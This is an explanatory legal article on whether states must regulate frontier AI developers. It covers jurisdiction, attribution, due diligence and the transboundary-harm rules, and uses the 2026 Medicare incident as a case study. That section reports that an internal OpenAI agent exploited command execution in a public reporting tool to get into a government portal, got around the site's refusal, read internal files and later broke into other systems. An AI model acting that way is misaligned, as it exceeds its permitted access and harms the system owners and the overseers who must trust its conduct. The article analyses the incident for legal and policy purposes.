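# The duty of states to regulate AI developers that threaten national or global security

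## Private AI developers, states and the meaning of jurisdiction

The duty of states to regulate AI developers is the idea that a government must make and enforce rules for companies within its reach whose AI systems could endanger its own population or other countries. Part of this duty rests on old rules of international law, and part is still a proposal. It concerns frontier developers, the companies and other bodies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States. Nearly all of them are private, and international law, which is mostly law between states, seldom places duties on private companies directly.

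### How a treaty reaches a company

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states must carry out in good faith the treaties they have agreed to, and a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not agreed to it. Companies such as OpenAI cannot sign treaties between states, and no state can sue them at the International Court of Justice, where only states can be parties to a case.

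States that want a treaty to change what companies do therefore work in two steps. The treaty obliges each party to act at home, such as by passing a licensing law or making certain conduct a crime. Once a party does so, the company answers to that party's statute, inspectors and courts. In Australia and the United Kingdom, a treaty creates no new duties under domestic law until parliament legislates. Dutch courts, and in some cases American ones, can apply a treaty provision directly, but only where the text is definite enough for a judge to use, and a clause that begins "each party shall adopt measures" rarely is. If a party never takes the second step, the company has broken no law, but the party has breached the treaty and cannot use gaps in its own legislation as an excuse under the Vienna Convention.

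International law sometimes applies directly to companies and individuals. The treaties behind the European Union allow its institutions to pass regulations that bind companies without any national statute. The Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, creates criminal liability for individuals, so the court could in principle try a company's director, but not the company. No rule prevents states from writing duties for AI companies directly into a treaty, but they would need an international body able to enforce those duties, and states have seldom been willing to create one.

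### Making rules, judging and enforcing

Whether a state can take the second step depends on its jurisdiction, meaning its legal authority to make rules, judge cases and enforce its decisions. Lawyers distinguish these powers because a state often has one without the others.

Jurisdiction to make rules (prescriptive jurisdiction) is the widest kind. Australia's parliament could require every AI developer in the world to report within three days when one of its AI agents breaks into a computer in Australia, and other states would have little ground for complaint. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority of a state's courts to hear a case, such as a claim for damages by the agency whose computer the AI agent broke into. Courts usually want the defendant to have some tie to the country, such as an office or regular business there.

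Jurisdiction to enforce covers coercive acts such as searching premises, seizing servers, arresting people and collecting fines, and it stops at the state's border. Australia would violate US sovereignty if it sent an inspector into a data centre in Texas to demand the logs, even if a sound Australian statute authorised the demand.

States can get round this by consent, which they often give in advance through agreements on extradition or sharing evidence. Australia's domestic security agency, ASIO, told a parliamentary committee in 2026 that it can apply for international production orders on national security grounds, and that these "may facilitate access to data from overseas artificial intelligence companies". Such an order can reach a company abroad because the other state has already agreed to the arrangement. ABC News reported ASIO's statement, and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute,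 a think tank, relayed the report in its news digest *Australia passes its Digital Duty of Care law* (2026).

### The five connecting factors

A state that makes rules for people or events beyond its borders normally has to show a connecting factor, a link that gives it authority over the actor or the event. Lawyers usually recognise five such factors.

*Territory* is the least disputed basis for jurisdiction. A state may regulate what happens on its soil, including conduct that only begins or ends there. A host state, where a developer trains, stores or runs its models, has this basis even if the developer is foreign.

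*Nationality* lets a state regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act. A company usually has the nationality of the country under whose law it was formed, though some legal systems use the location of its headquarters instead. A developer's home state is the state whose nationality it has.

*Effects* is the factor that matters most to countries without a large AI industry, and the most contested. It covers conduct abroad by foreigners that has substantial consequences inside the state. American courts developed it in competition cases from 1945 onwards, despite long protests from Britain and other trading partners, and the EU's highest court accepted a version of it in 2017. An affected state, meaning one where a developer's activity causes or threatens harm, will often have to rely on it. If an AI agent has entered a computer inside the country, though, the state can usually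 base its claim on territory as well, since part of the act took place there.

*Protection of vital interests* allows a state to legislate against foreigners abroad who threaten its security or basic functions. The standard cases are espionage and the forging of currency or passports. The principle would be attractive for AI because the state need not wait for damage to occur. However, governments have limited it to a fairly short list of offences, and a broad reading would meet resistance.

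Under the *universality* principle, any state may prosecute a few crimes, including piracy, genocide and torture, even if it has no link to them. These crimes do not include any AI offence, and states would have to agree to add one.

Some lists include the nationality of the victim as a sixth factor. Several states will often have a good claim to jurisdiction over the same event, and international law has no general order of priority among them. This problem is worse when a developer is spread over several countries.

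### The Lotus judgment

The classic authority on the difference between making rules and enforcing them is the *Lotus* case. On 2 August 1926 the French mail steamer *Lotus* collided with the Turkish collier *Boz-Kourt* on the high seas near Lesbos. The *Boz-Kourt* sank, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkish authorities arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer on watch, and a court sentenced him to 80 days in prison and a fine. France protested that only it could try him, because the ship flew the French flag. The two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice.

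The judges split six to six in September 1927, and the president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey. The court held that a state, unless some rule permits it, "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State". It gave states far more freedom to make laws and try cases within their own borders. There, a state may legislate for events abroad and try them unless a rule prohibits this, and France could not show such a rule. The deaths had occurred on a Turkish ship, which the court treated like Turkish territory. It also mattered that Demons had come to Turkey, because Turkey would have lost if its police had boarded the *Lotus* in Marseille to fetch him.

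States have since reversed the result of the Lotus judgment. Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, only the flag state or the officer's own state may prosecute after a collision on the high seas. Many lawyers also reject the view that a state may legislate on anything that no rule forbids, and governments now tend to defend their laws on foreign conduct by citing a connecting factor. Hardly anybody disputes the judgment's ban on enforcement abroad. For AI, the older and newer readings usually give much the same answer, because an agent that enters a foreign server rather closely resembles the collision. Its conduct starts under one state's authority and does its damage under another's.

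### National and global threats

How far a state can protect itself with these powers depends on whom the threat would harm. A national security threat mainly endangers one state's government, infrastructure or political life, while a global threat endangers all states, including those with no AI industry and no say over the developers.

Britain faced a threat to its national security in November 2026, when a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions locked claimants out of the online systems for benefits and pensions. ASPI's *Early Edition* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that AI had enabled the attack. Australia faced a milder threat when an influence operation run from Iran used OpenAI's ChatGPT to invent Western journalists. One of them, "Alice Johnson", published articles and posts about Australia's role in the war between the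 US and Iran. ASPI notes that OpenAI itself disclosed the campaign. The case involved three states because OpenAI is based in the US, the operators worked from Iran, and the political interest at stake was Australia's.

The loss of human control over AI is the usual example of a global threat. According to ASPI, experts at Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, told Burnham that AI could advance beyond people's ability to supervise and control it if it keeps developing as it does now. This forecast is contested, but if it came true, the effects could not be confined to one country.

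A second global threat, already emerging, is the speed with which attackers can exploit flaws in software that every country runs. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026), issued with its partner agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US), warned that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and its exploitation. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an article in the Australian Computer Society's magazine Information Age, mentions that Australia had to take several government websites down for urgent repairs in October 2026 after security researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language. Any other state with websites written in that language had the same flaws to repair.

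When a developer threatens one state's security, that state has a strong motive to act and usually a clear connecting factor on which to base jurisdiction. When the threat is global, every state has some claim to make rules, but only the home and host states can enter the developer's premises to enforce them, and those states may consider their share of the danger small compared with the revenue the developer brings them.

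### The Medicare incident

The best documented case of a developer's own system entering another state's computers concerns Australia. Medicare is the country's universal health insurance programme. Services Australia, the agency responsible for it, keeps a website of Medicare statistics that researchers use.

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks with many steps on its own, had the job of researching medical spending. It lacked the typical safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a reconstruction from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Then, between about 4 and 5 in the morning of 19 June, Australian eastern time, it turned to the Medicare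 portal and got in. (In California it was still 18 June, the date in most other reports.)

OpenAI later told Services Australia that the model had needed no account or password, because it discovered that the server would execute commands submitted via the portal's public reporting tool. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records, personal information or credentials. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that, according to the company, the agent obtained material including aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the portal's contents "non-sensitive" but objected that the agent had found a way around the site's refusal.

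The extent of the agents' contact with other Australian sites is less clear. In September Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, described their dealings with three more government sites as "entirely normal" and limited to public information. Less than two weeks later OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, within at least five federal and state government websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The agents' failed attempt to access non-public data at the Institute of Health and Welfare, one of the three sites Marles referred to, is also hard to reconcile with his description.

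OpenAI did not notice any of this at the time. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, a US platform for sharing AI models, and the company then began to search its records of past training and evaluation runs. By 12 August, 54 days after the Medicare entry, its security team had documented it. OpenAI waited another 29 days to tell Australia, sending an email about a "security vulnerability" at 2.42 am on 10 September to an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on the Guardian's reporting, says the email was five paragraphs long.

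Australia was responsible for some of the later delay. Staff at Services Australia saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after the email arrived. According to Bot Mutiny, Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. Albanese made the breach public two days later. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) described the breach as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

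On 6 October a joint parliamentary committee on AI questioned OpenAI in Sydney. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, declined to appear, and that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, flew in from the United States and opened with an apology. The committee could not compel a witness who stayed in America, a small example of the *Lotus* rule. Kwon said the company had held back because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. Information Age reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents of this type. An affected state may thus depend on the developer even to learn that an incident happened.

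The government's own inquiry had started on the day of the public announcement. The *Terms of Reference* from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet covered reporting requirements, AI firms' obligations during an incident, how such incidents are handled inside government, and whether existing offences and penalties were adequate. The review produced 18 recommendations, and Albanese accepted them all on 10 November. The government has withheld the full report, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons.

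The third recommendation is that the Australian government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). This is weaker than the compulsory reporting described in headlines. Albanese went further than the recommendation when he spoke to reporters, promising both compulsory reporting and a regulator that could impose significant penalties. The legislation is due in 2027. Until it passes, developers can choose whether to tell Australia about such a breach, as OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

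Nobody has established whether OpenAI broke Australian law, and Albanese avoided a direct answer. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an aggregated news item, reports that the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. It also asserts that the agent broke no current law, which nobody has shown. Australia probably has jurisdiction even if the conduct took place wholly abroad, because its Criminal Code covers unauthorised access to restricted data when a result of the conduct occurs in Australia. Proving that a person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised looks much harder when a model's output determined the route. One of the review's suggestions, a "failure to prevent" offence, would avoid that problem by holding a company liable when its model does harm that the company took no reasonable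 steps to stop.

The parliamentary committee followed in late November with 46 recommendations of its own, summarised in *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) by the law firm Piper Alderman. The committee wants independent evaluators inside frontier developers, with access like an employee's. It suggests that developers that train their models outside Australia meet the same requirements through the network of national AI safety institutes, evidently because an Australian statute cannot give an evaluator the right to enter a laboratory in California.

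The incident raises three legal questions. The first is whether the act was OpenAI's alone or also that of the United States. For it to be the United States' act, the law would have to treat OpenAI's conduct as the state's own, which is called attribution. The second is who had to prevent the incident, and in particular whether the United States, as home state, owed Australia due diligence, meaning the measures reasonably expected of a state to prevent harm. The third is who could regulate the company. Both countries could make rules for it, the United States because OpenAI is an American company and Australia because the server and the consequences were Australian. Australia could enforce its rules against whatever staff, assets and business OpenAI has in Australia, but it would need American consent to enforce them at the company's offices in San Francisco.

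## When a state answers for a private company's conduct

Under international law, a state can be held responsible in connection with a company's conduct either because that conduct is attributed to the state or because the state failed to prevent harm that the company alone caused. An affected state can argue both in the same case. To prove attribution, it must show a close tie between the government and the company's act, while to prove a failure to prevent harm, it must show what the government knew or should have known and what it neglected to do.

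The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) sets out the rules on attribution. The Commission is a United Nations body of legal experts. The UN General Assembly took note of the articles in December 2001 and commended them to governments. They are not a treaty, but courts treat most of them as customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow in practice and accept as binding. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it, which can include a failure to act, breaches one of its international obligations.

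The law does not normally attribute a private company's conduct to a state. The International Law Commission acknowledged that the law could in theory attribute to a state everything its citizens and companies do, but gave two reasons why it does not: a state should answer for what it does as an organisation, and people who act on their own account are autonomous. Three imaginary companies illustrate how narrow the exceptions are. The commercial developer sells the public access to its models, the defence contractor supplies models to the armed forces, and the directed developer trains a model in a run that government officials control.

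### Organs and public powers

Under Article 4, anything a state's organs do in their official capacity counts as an act of the state. Organs include parliaments, courts, ministries, the police and the governments of federal units such as California. A state cannot escape responsibility by denying that a body is one of its organs when it in fact acts as one.

None of the three developers would normally be a state organ, even if the government owned all its shares, because international law generally treats companies as separate from their owners. In the *Bosnian Genocide* case (2007), the International Court of Justice (ICJ) accepted that a group without official status can count as an organ, but only if it depends on the state so completely that it is merely the state's instrument. A developer that acts under state direction but has its own investors, customers and managers would fall far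 short of that test. The officials who direct it are state organs, though, so their orders are acts of the state. So are the defence ministry's decisions about what to buy from its contractor and which safeguards to require.

Article 5 covers bodies outside the government that a law empowers to exercise governmental authority. The International Law Commission's examples include private security firms that guard prisons and may detain and discipline inmates, and a railway company with police powers. The state answers for the railway company's policing, but not for its ticket sales. Under Article 7, the state still answers if the company goes beyond its powers while using them.

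The commercial developer has no public powers, and a government licence to train a large model would not give it any. The Commission stated explicitly that a law must specifically authorise the exercise of public authority, and that permission under general regulation is not enough. Licensing AI developers therefore does not by itself make their conduct attributable to the state. The defence contractor is also engaged in commerce when it sells a model to the army, as it would be if it sold lorries. That would change if a statute allowed its staff to run cyber operations or intercept communications for the state. The directed developer also falls outside Article 5 unless a law gives it such powers, so whether its conduct is attributable to the state depends on Article 8.

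### Instructions and effective control

Article 8 attributes private conduct to a state if the person or group was in fact acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is enough, but it must relate to the particular conduct that broke international law, so general influence over the company does not count.

The leading case is *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). In the 1980s the United States financed, trained and equipped the contras, an armed group fighting the Nicaraguan government. Nicaragua argued that this made the United States responsible for the contras' violations of the laws of war. The ICJ held the United States responsible for its own conduct, including its support for the contras, but refused to attribute the contras' conduct in general to it. The contras' heavy dependence on US subsidies and other support did not show that the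 United States had ordered or enforced the violations. To make the United States responsible for them, Nicaragua had to prove that it had "effective control of the military or paramilitary operations" in which they took place.

Judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found the "effective control" test too strict. In *Tadić* (1999) they required only "overall control" of an organised armed group, meaning that the state helped plan and supervise the group's operations as well as paying for them. This looser test makes it harder for a government to avoid responsibility for a proxy by never giving it a specific order. The International Law Commission pointed out that the tribunal was deciding the responsibility of individuals, which is a different question from the responsibility of states. In *Bosnian Genocide* the ICJ kept effective control as the test for state responsibility,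 reasoning that overall control would make states answer for conduct too remote from their own organs.

*Nicaragua* largely settles the case of the commercial developer. The company's conduct is not the state's, even if the government offers it tax breaks, cheap land and diplomatic support and badly wants it to beat foreign rivals. The state's responsibility for a defence contractor depends on what the ministry asked for. If the ministry orders the company to enter a foreign network, the intrusion is the state's act. If it orders software for planning supplies, and the resulting agent breaks into a foreign port's computers without being told to, the state is probably not responsible under Article 8. In the Commission's view, a state that gives lawful instructions to people outside its organs does not generally bear the risk that they will carry out those instructions unlawfully.

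Attribution is hard to decide when a state directs the developer. Suppose that officials choose the tasks for a training run, decide whether the model has internet access and can stop the run at any time. They probably have effective control of the run. If an AI agent then enters a hospital's server in another country, though nobody wanted it to, the state's lawyers can cite the International Law Commission's commentary, which excludes from attribution conduct that was only incidental to an operation and "escaped from the State's direction or control". The hospital's government can cite another passage of the commentary, in which the Commission accepted attribution for acts committed under a state's effective control even if those responsible ignored particular instructions.

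No international court has had to choose between these passages in a case involving an AI system. The hospital's government probably has the better argument if the officials themselves decided to give the system internet access or removed the safeguards, since the intrusion then resulted from something they controlled. Its case is much weaker if they only set a goal and a budget and left the engineering to the company.

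Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, a commentary by staff of the non-profit Partnership on AI, states that the actions of AI agents "are not directly attributable to a state". This is right in the sense that the 2001 articles concern people and organisations, not software. But a lawyer can usually avoid the problem by looking at whoever deployed the agent. If an intelligence service runs an agent against a foreign ministry, the operation is the service's conduct, as it would be with any other tool.

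### Conduct that a state adopts

Under Article 11, a state becomes responsible for private conduct after the event if, and to the extent that, it acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own. The model for this rule is the *Tehran Hostages* case (1980). Militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979, and the ICJ did not regard the initial seizure as Iran's act. Later that month, Ayatollah Khomeini announced that the occupation would continue in order to put pressure on the United States, and other Iranian authorities complied. The ICJ held that this policy turned the continuing occupation into an act of the Iranian state.

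A state does not normally become responsible for a company's conduct just by approving of it. If an AI agent run by any of the three developers copied files from a foreign ministry and a president praised the company's engineers, the praise would be offensive but would not make the theft the state's act. That would change if the government told the company to keep the access open and used it as a matter of policy. The International Law Commission noted that a state can also take on responsibility for conduct that it regrets and tried to prevent, provided that it clearly intends to do so. Governments therefore have a reason to word their apologies for a company carefully.

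### Failing to prevent harm

A state can be responsible for failing to prevent harm even if none of these rules applies. In that case the wrongful act is the government's own omission, which is attributable to the state under Article 4 because ministries and parliaments are state organs. After gunmen murdered an Italian general and members of his border commission on Greek soil in 1923, jurists advising the League of Nations wrote that a state answers for such a crime only if it neglected to take reasonable measures to prevent it and to pursue the criminals. This standard is called due diligence. Six decisions show what it requires of a state and how far it extends to companies.

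*Trail Smelter* (1938 and 1941) is the closest case to a dispute about a private developer. A privately owned smelter at Trail in British Columbia, a few miles north of the border, emitted sulphur dioxide that damaged crops and timber in Washington State. An arbitral tribunal found that no state may use its territory, or permit others to use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. It ordered Canada to pay $78,000 for damage between 1932 and 1937 and set rules for the smelter's future operation, including limits on its emissions.

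The Trail Smelter award supports a duty to control private polluters better than it supports any precise standard of care. Canada had already agreed to pay 350,000 dollars for earlier damage and had accepted arbitration, so it did not really contest its responsibility. The tribunal also wrote that Canada was responsible for the smelter's conduct without examining whether the Canadian government had been careless.

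In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the ICJ held Albania responsible for not warning approaching ships about mines in its waters, although nobody proved who had laid them. Two British destroyers had struck the mines in October 1946, and more than 40 sailors died. The Court refused to infer that Albania knew about the mines merely because the waters were Albanian. But it allowed Britain to rely on circumstantial evidence, because a state has exclusive control of its territory and a foreign victim can seldom investigate there. Albania had watched the channel closely, and the judges concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without its knowledge. They based its responsibility partly on a general duty of states not to knowingly let others use their territory against the rights of other states.

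Iran's capacity to act also mattered in *Tehran Hostages*. Before Khomeini's announcement, the occupation was not yet Iran's own act, but Iran had already breached its duty to protect the embassy. The ICJ found that the authorities knew of that duty and of the embassy's calls for help, had the means to respond and did nothing. They had ended an earlier attack on the same embassy in February 1979, which was evidence that they were not powerless.

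*Pulp Mills* (2010) is the most useful decision on regulation. Uruguay had authorised two foreign-owned pulp mills on the river that forms its border with Argentina, and Argentina complained of pollution under a treaty on the use of the river. The ICJ held that due diligence requires states to adopt appropriate rules, enforce them with a certain vigilance and monitor both public and private operators. It also held that general international law requires an environmental impact assessment when an industrial project may cause significant harm across a border. Uruguay breached the treaty by failing to inform and notify before it authorised the mills, but Argentina did not prove that Uruguay had failed to exercise due diligence against pollution. In 2011 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea took a similar approach to states' duties over private seabed miners.

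*Bosnian Genocide* is the clearest example of a state being held responsible for failing to prevent conduct that was not attributed to it. Bosnian Serb forces murdered more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica in July 1995. Serbia had financed and supplied these forces, but the ICJ did not attribute the genocide to Serbia because the forces were not Serbian state organs and Serbia did not have effective control of the killings. The Court nevertheless held that Serbia had violated its duty under the Genocide Convention to prevent the crime, because Serbia had considerable influence over the Bosnian Serb leaders, should have been aware of a serious risk of genocide and took no steps to avert it.

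The ICJ stressed that a state's capacity to influence events depends on its political and other links to those involved, as well as on its distance from the events. To establish a breach, Bosnia did not have to prove that an effort by Serbia would have succeeded. Compensation required something close to that proof, and the Court refused it because nobody could show with enough certainty that Serbia could have averted the genocide. The Court also warned that it was interpreting the Genocide Convention, not laying down a general law of prevention.

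### The climate opinion

The ICJ gave its advisory opinion on climate change on 23 July 2025. More states and international organisations took part in the hearings than in any earlier case, according to Clifford Chance's *The ICJ clarifies the legal duty of States to safeguard the climate* (2025). The General Assembly had asked what states must do to protect the climate, and what the legal consequences are for states that have caused significant harm by their "acts and omissions" (question reproduced in ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*, 2025). An advisory opinion does not bind states as a judgment binds the parties to a case, but governments and courts give it great weight.

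Most greenhouse gases come from private companies and households, so the Court had to address the objection that the state does not emit them. It answered, in a passage quoted in a University of Auckland commentary, that a state may be responsible if it fails to take "the necessary regulatory and legislative measures" to limit emissions from private actors under its jurisdiction. *ICJ Advisory Opinion on States' climate-related obligations*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, explains that the failure to regulate can itself be a wrongful act attributable to the state. The claimant therefore need not attribute a power company's emissions to the government.

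Freshfields' *ICJ issues landmark Advisory Opinion on States’ legal obligations* notes that the duty arises under both the climate treaties and other international law. CWRRR's *The ICJ Says Climate Action is a Legal Duty for All Countries* points out that the Court read Article 4(2) of the Paris Agreement as requiring due diligence in taking domestic measures, including measures about private activities. The Court found that customary law, which also binds states outside the treaty, imposes a separate duty to prevent significant environmental harm.

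The judges gave little detail on how states should regulate companies. Völkerrechtsblog's *The Private Life of the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* contrasts this with an opinion the Inter-American Court of Human Rights issued three weeks earlier, which listed concrete measures, such as laws requiring companies to carry out their own due diligence. The Inter-American list would be the more practical model for drafting AI legislation, although it rests on human rights law and the treaties of one region.

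The ICJ's reasoning about private actors could apply to AI developers, because it isn't specific to greenhouse gases. But the court's findings about knowledge and harm rested on decades of climate science that governments had approved, and there is no comparable agreement about the dangers of frontier models. Slaughter and May report that Judge Nolte cautioned that even climate science cannot determine the extent of a state's wrongfulness. A claim about AI would also have to overcome doubts about whether the customary duty covers harm done through software.

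### What a claimant has to prove

Together, these decisions require a claimant to show that the state knew of the danger or should have foreseen it, was able to act, and did less than was reasonable. Besson (2023), in *Due Diligence in International Law*, lists factors that make the standard stricter or milder, including the state's control over the source of the danger and the vulnerability of those it protects.

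The knowledge requirement is likely to be the hardest to apply to AI. Just Security observes that states usually answer for foreseeable harm, while an agent's actions may be unpredictable. Much depends on how precisely a government must have foreseen the event. A government could hardly predict that a particular agent would enter a particular server, but it might well foresee that agents with internet access and weak safeguards will sometimes break into computers. *Bosnian Genocide* supports the broader reading, because the Court required awareness of a serious risk, not certainty. On that reading, each incident a developer discloses makes it harder for the developer's home state to claim that it could not have foreseen the next one.

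A state is responsible only if it also had the capacity to act. A home state can usually inspect a developer's offices, demand its records and stop a training run, or pass a law that allows this. A small host state with one foreign-owned data centre and no engineers able to evaluate a model has less capacity, so its duty is less demanding. It should still do what it can, such as asking the operator what runs there and passing on warnings. Lack of capacity is a weak excuse for a government that had plenty of money and expertise but chose not to build a regulator.

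The more likely and severe the harm, the more a state must do to act reasonably. For a chatbot that sometimes gives foreign users bad travel advice, ordinary consumer law is probably enough. If a model could help its users shut down power grids abroad, due diligence might require tests before release, secure storage of the model and officials with the power to delay its release. The burdens of regulation also count, since the law does not require a state to ban every useful activity that carries some risk. International courts have given no formula for this balance, and two competent governments could reach different results without either breaching its duty.

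### Breach without a law or without harm

Due diligence is an obligation of conduct, so the state must make a proper effort but does not guarantee the outcome. Under an obligation of result, the state is in breach whenever the outcome is not achieved. The International Law Commission cites a European human rights case in which the judges held that Austria had to take reasonable measures to keep a lawful march peaceful but could not guarantee that it would be. A treaty that requires each party to enact a uniform law by a deadline imposes an obligation of result, so a party that misses the deadline is in breach however hard it tried.

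Under *Pulp Mills*, a duty of effort includes making appropriate rules, so a state can breach it by having no law. Suppose one state licenses developers, inspects them and fines those who break the rules. A developer deceives the inspectors, and its AI agent disables a hospital abroad. The state may well have met its duty despite the harm. A neighbouring state that knows of the same danger but leaves its developers without any rules has made no effort it could point to. Its government cannot blame parliament or, in a federal state, a province, because these are organs of the state too.

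A state without a special AI act could argue that its computer crime statutes, negligence law and powers over critical infrastructure already cover the danger, and sometimes it would be right. The claimant would have to show a gap that mattered, for example that no official had the power to examine a model before the developer connected it to the internet. A strict AI act would not satisfy *Pulp Mills* if the state had no staff to enforce it.

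A claimant state must show actual harm only if the obligation in question requires it. The International Law Commission rejected any general rule that damage is necessary, giving the example of a treaty that obliges its parties to enact a uniform law. If one party fails to enact the law, the others can complain without having suffered any loss. Similarly, if an AI treaty required each party to license frontier developers by a certain date, a party that missed the date would be in breach even if no accident had occurred.

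An early complaint is harder to sustain when the duty is to prevent an event. Under Article 14 of the 2001 articles, a state breaches such a duty when the event occurs. Consistent with this, the ICJ held in *Bosnian Genocide* that a state is responsible for failing to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place. Some lawyers reply that a state must be in breach of a duty of effort when it fails to make the effort, and that waiting for the catastrophe defeats the purpose of prevention. *Pulp Mills* partly supports them, because Uruguay breached its duties to inform and notify although Argentina had not proved any pollution, but those were separate treaty duties. Under customary law alone, a state that fears a neighbour's unregulated developers probably has a stronger case for demanding information and consultation than for claiming that the neighbour's lack of a statute is already a breach.

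### Both routes applied to the Medicare incident

Australia would almost certainly fail if it tried to attribute the Medicare intrusion of June 2026 to the United States. OpenAI is not an American state organ, it was not using public powers when its agent researched medical spending, and nothing made public suggests that US officials directed the run or later adopted the intrusion as their own. Even a large defence contract would not change this unless it covered that run. Australia could more easily argue that the United States failed to prevent the intrusion, but this would still be difficult. The United States clearly had the capacity to regulate OpenAI, but Australia would have to show that the US government should have foreseen intrusions of this type and that American law was inadequate to prevent them. Australia could not easily rely on the duty to warn from *Corfu Channel*, because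 OpenAI itself did not find the intrusion until August and there is no public evidence that US officials knew of it earlier. The harm was also slight, as far as anyone has established, which would weaken a claim based on a duty to prevent significant harm. The United States would find it harder to defend itself over a similar intrusion in future, because the Medicare case has put it on notice.

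## Whether states already have a duty to regulate AI developers

International law has no rule written for frontier AI developers. The first binding treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe adopted in May 2024, contains only very general requirements. A duty to regulate these developers would therefore have to follow from rules that states made for other purposes, and lawyers have tried to derive it in two ways. One argument starts from the duty to stop private activities from harming other countries, which was the basis for the smelter and pulp mill cases. The other starts from the human right to life and adds the precautionary principle, under which governments should not wait for scientific certainty before acting against a grave danger. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) sets out this second argument at length.

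All these rules are older than AI, but that gives a government only a weak objection to applying them. Another Just Security commentary points out that the ICJ has applied the ban on the use of force and the laws of war to every kind of weapon, whatever its technology, and that most international rules are general enough to cover new developments. Old rules can therefore apply to AI, but whether a particular rule does depends on its terms.

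### The argument from transboundary harm

The argument has four premises:

1. A state must take reasonable measures to prevent activities under its jurisdiction from causing significant harm in other states.
2. This duty covers harm done through software, as well as harm done through smoke or polluted water.
3. The development of frontier models carries a risk of such harm, and governments can foresee it.
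4. Reasonable measures against the risk include making rules for developers and enforcing them.

Hardly any government disputes that the basic duty of prevention applies to pollution. The International Law Commission (2001) noted that the ICJ had confirmed the duty in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. The Commission also set out what the duty involves in 19 articles, which are separate from the articles on state responsibility it finished the same year. The National University of Singapore's Centre for International Law reproduces the 19 articles as *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001).

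Suppose that these articles applied to a developer that planned to train a model able to disable power grids. The state where the training takes place, which the articles call the state of origin, would have to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm abroad or at least minimise the risk. It would need legislation and a monitoring system. The developer would need the state's authorisation before starting or making any major change, and the state would have to base its decision on an assessment of the possible harm in other countries. If the assessment showed a significant risk to a neighbour, the state of origin would have to notify it, hand over the technical information and wait up to six months for a reply before deciding. The state of origin could withhold information vital to its national security or to protecting industrial secrets. The neighbour could insist on consultations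 but, according to the Commission's commentary, would have no veto.

This is close to a licensing treaty for AI. But states never turned the articles into a treaty, and the United Nations page *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, last updated in 2015, lists no instrument based on them. A government could therefore object that the articles do not bind it. The usual reply is that their core restates customary law, which binds states anyway. That is right for the duty to take appropriate measures, and *Pulp Mills* supports requiring impact assessments for industrial projects. The reply is much less convincing for details like the six-month wait, which look more like the Commission's own proposals.

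### Physical consequences

The wording of Article 1 is a bigger obstacle. It limits the articles to activities that risk significant transboundary harm "through their physical consequences". The Commission chose this wording to exclude the effects of monetary, social and economic policies, such as a rise in interest rates that ruins foreign borrowers. In its final commentary, it added that the harm must come from a physical quality of the activity itself, and gave the example of a weapons stockpile. The articles cover the risk of an accidental explosion, because it comes from the properties of the explosives, but not the risk that somebody uses the weapons in a war.

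Some harm from AI would easily pass this test. If the gas turbines at a data centre polluted the air across a border, lawyers could treat the case like *Trail Smelter*. But the harm that most worries governments travels as data. An agent that shut down the ventilators in a foreign hospital would cause physical harm, but that harm would not result from a physical property of model training, as fumes result from smelting. An agent that only read confidential files would cause no physical harm.

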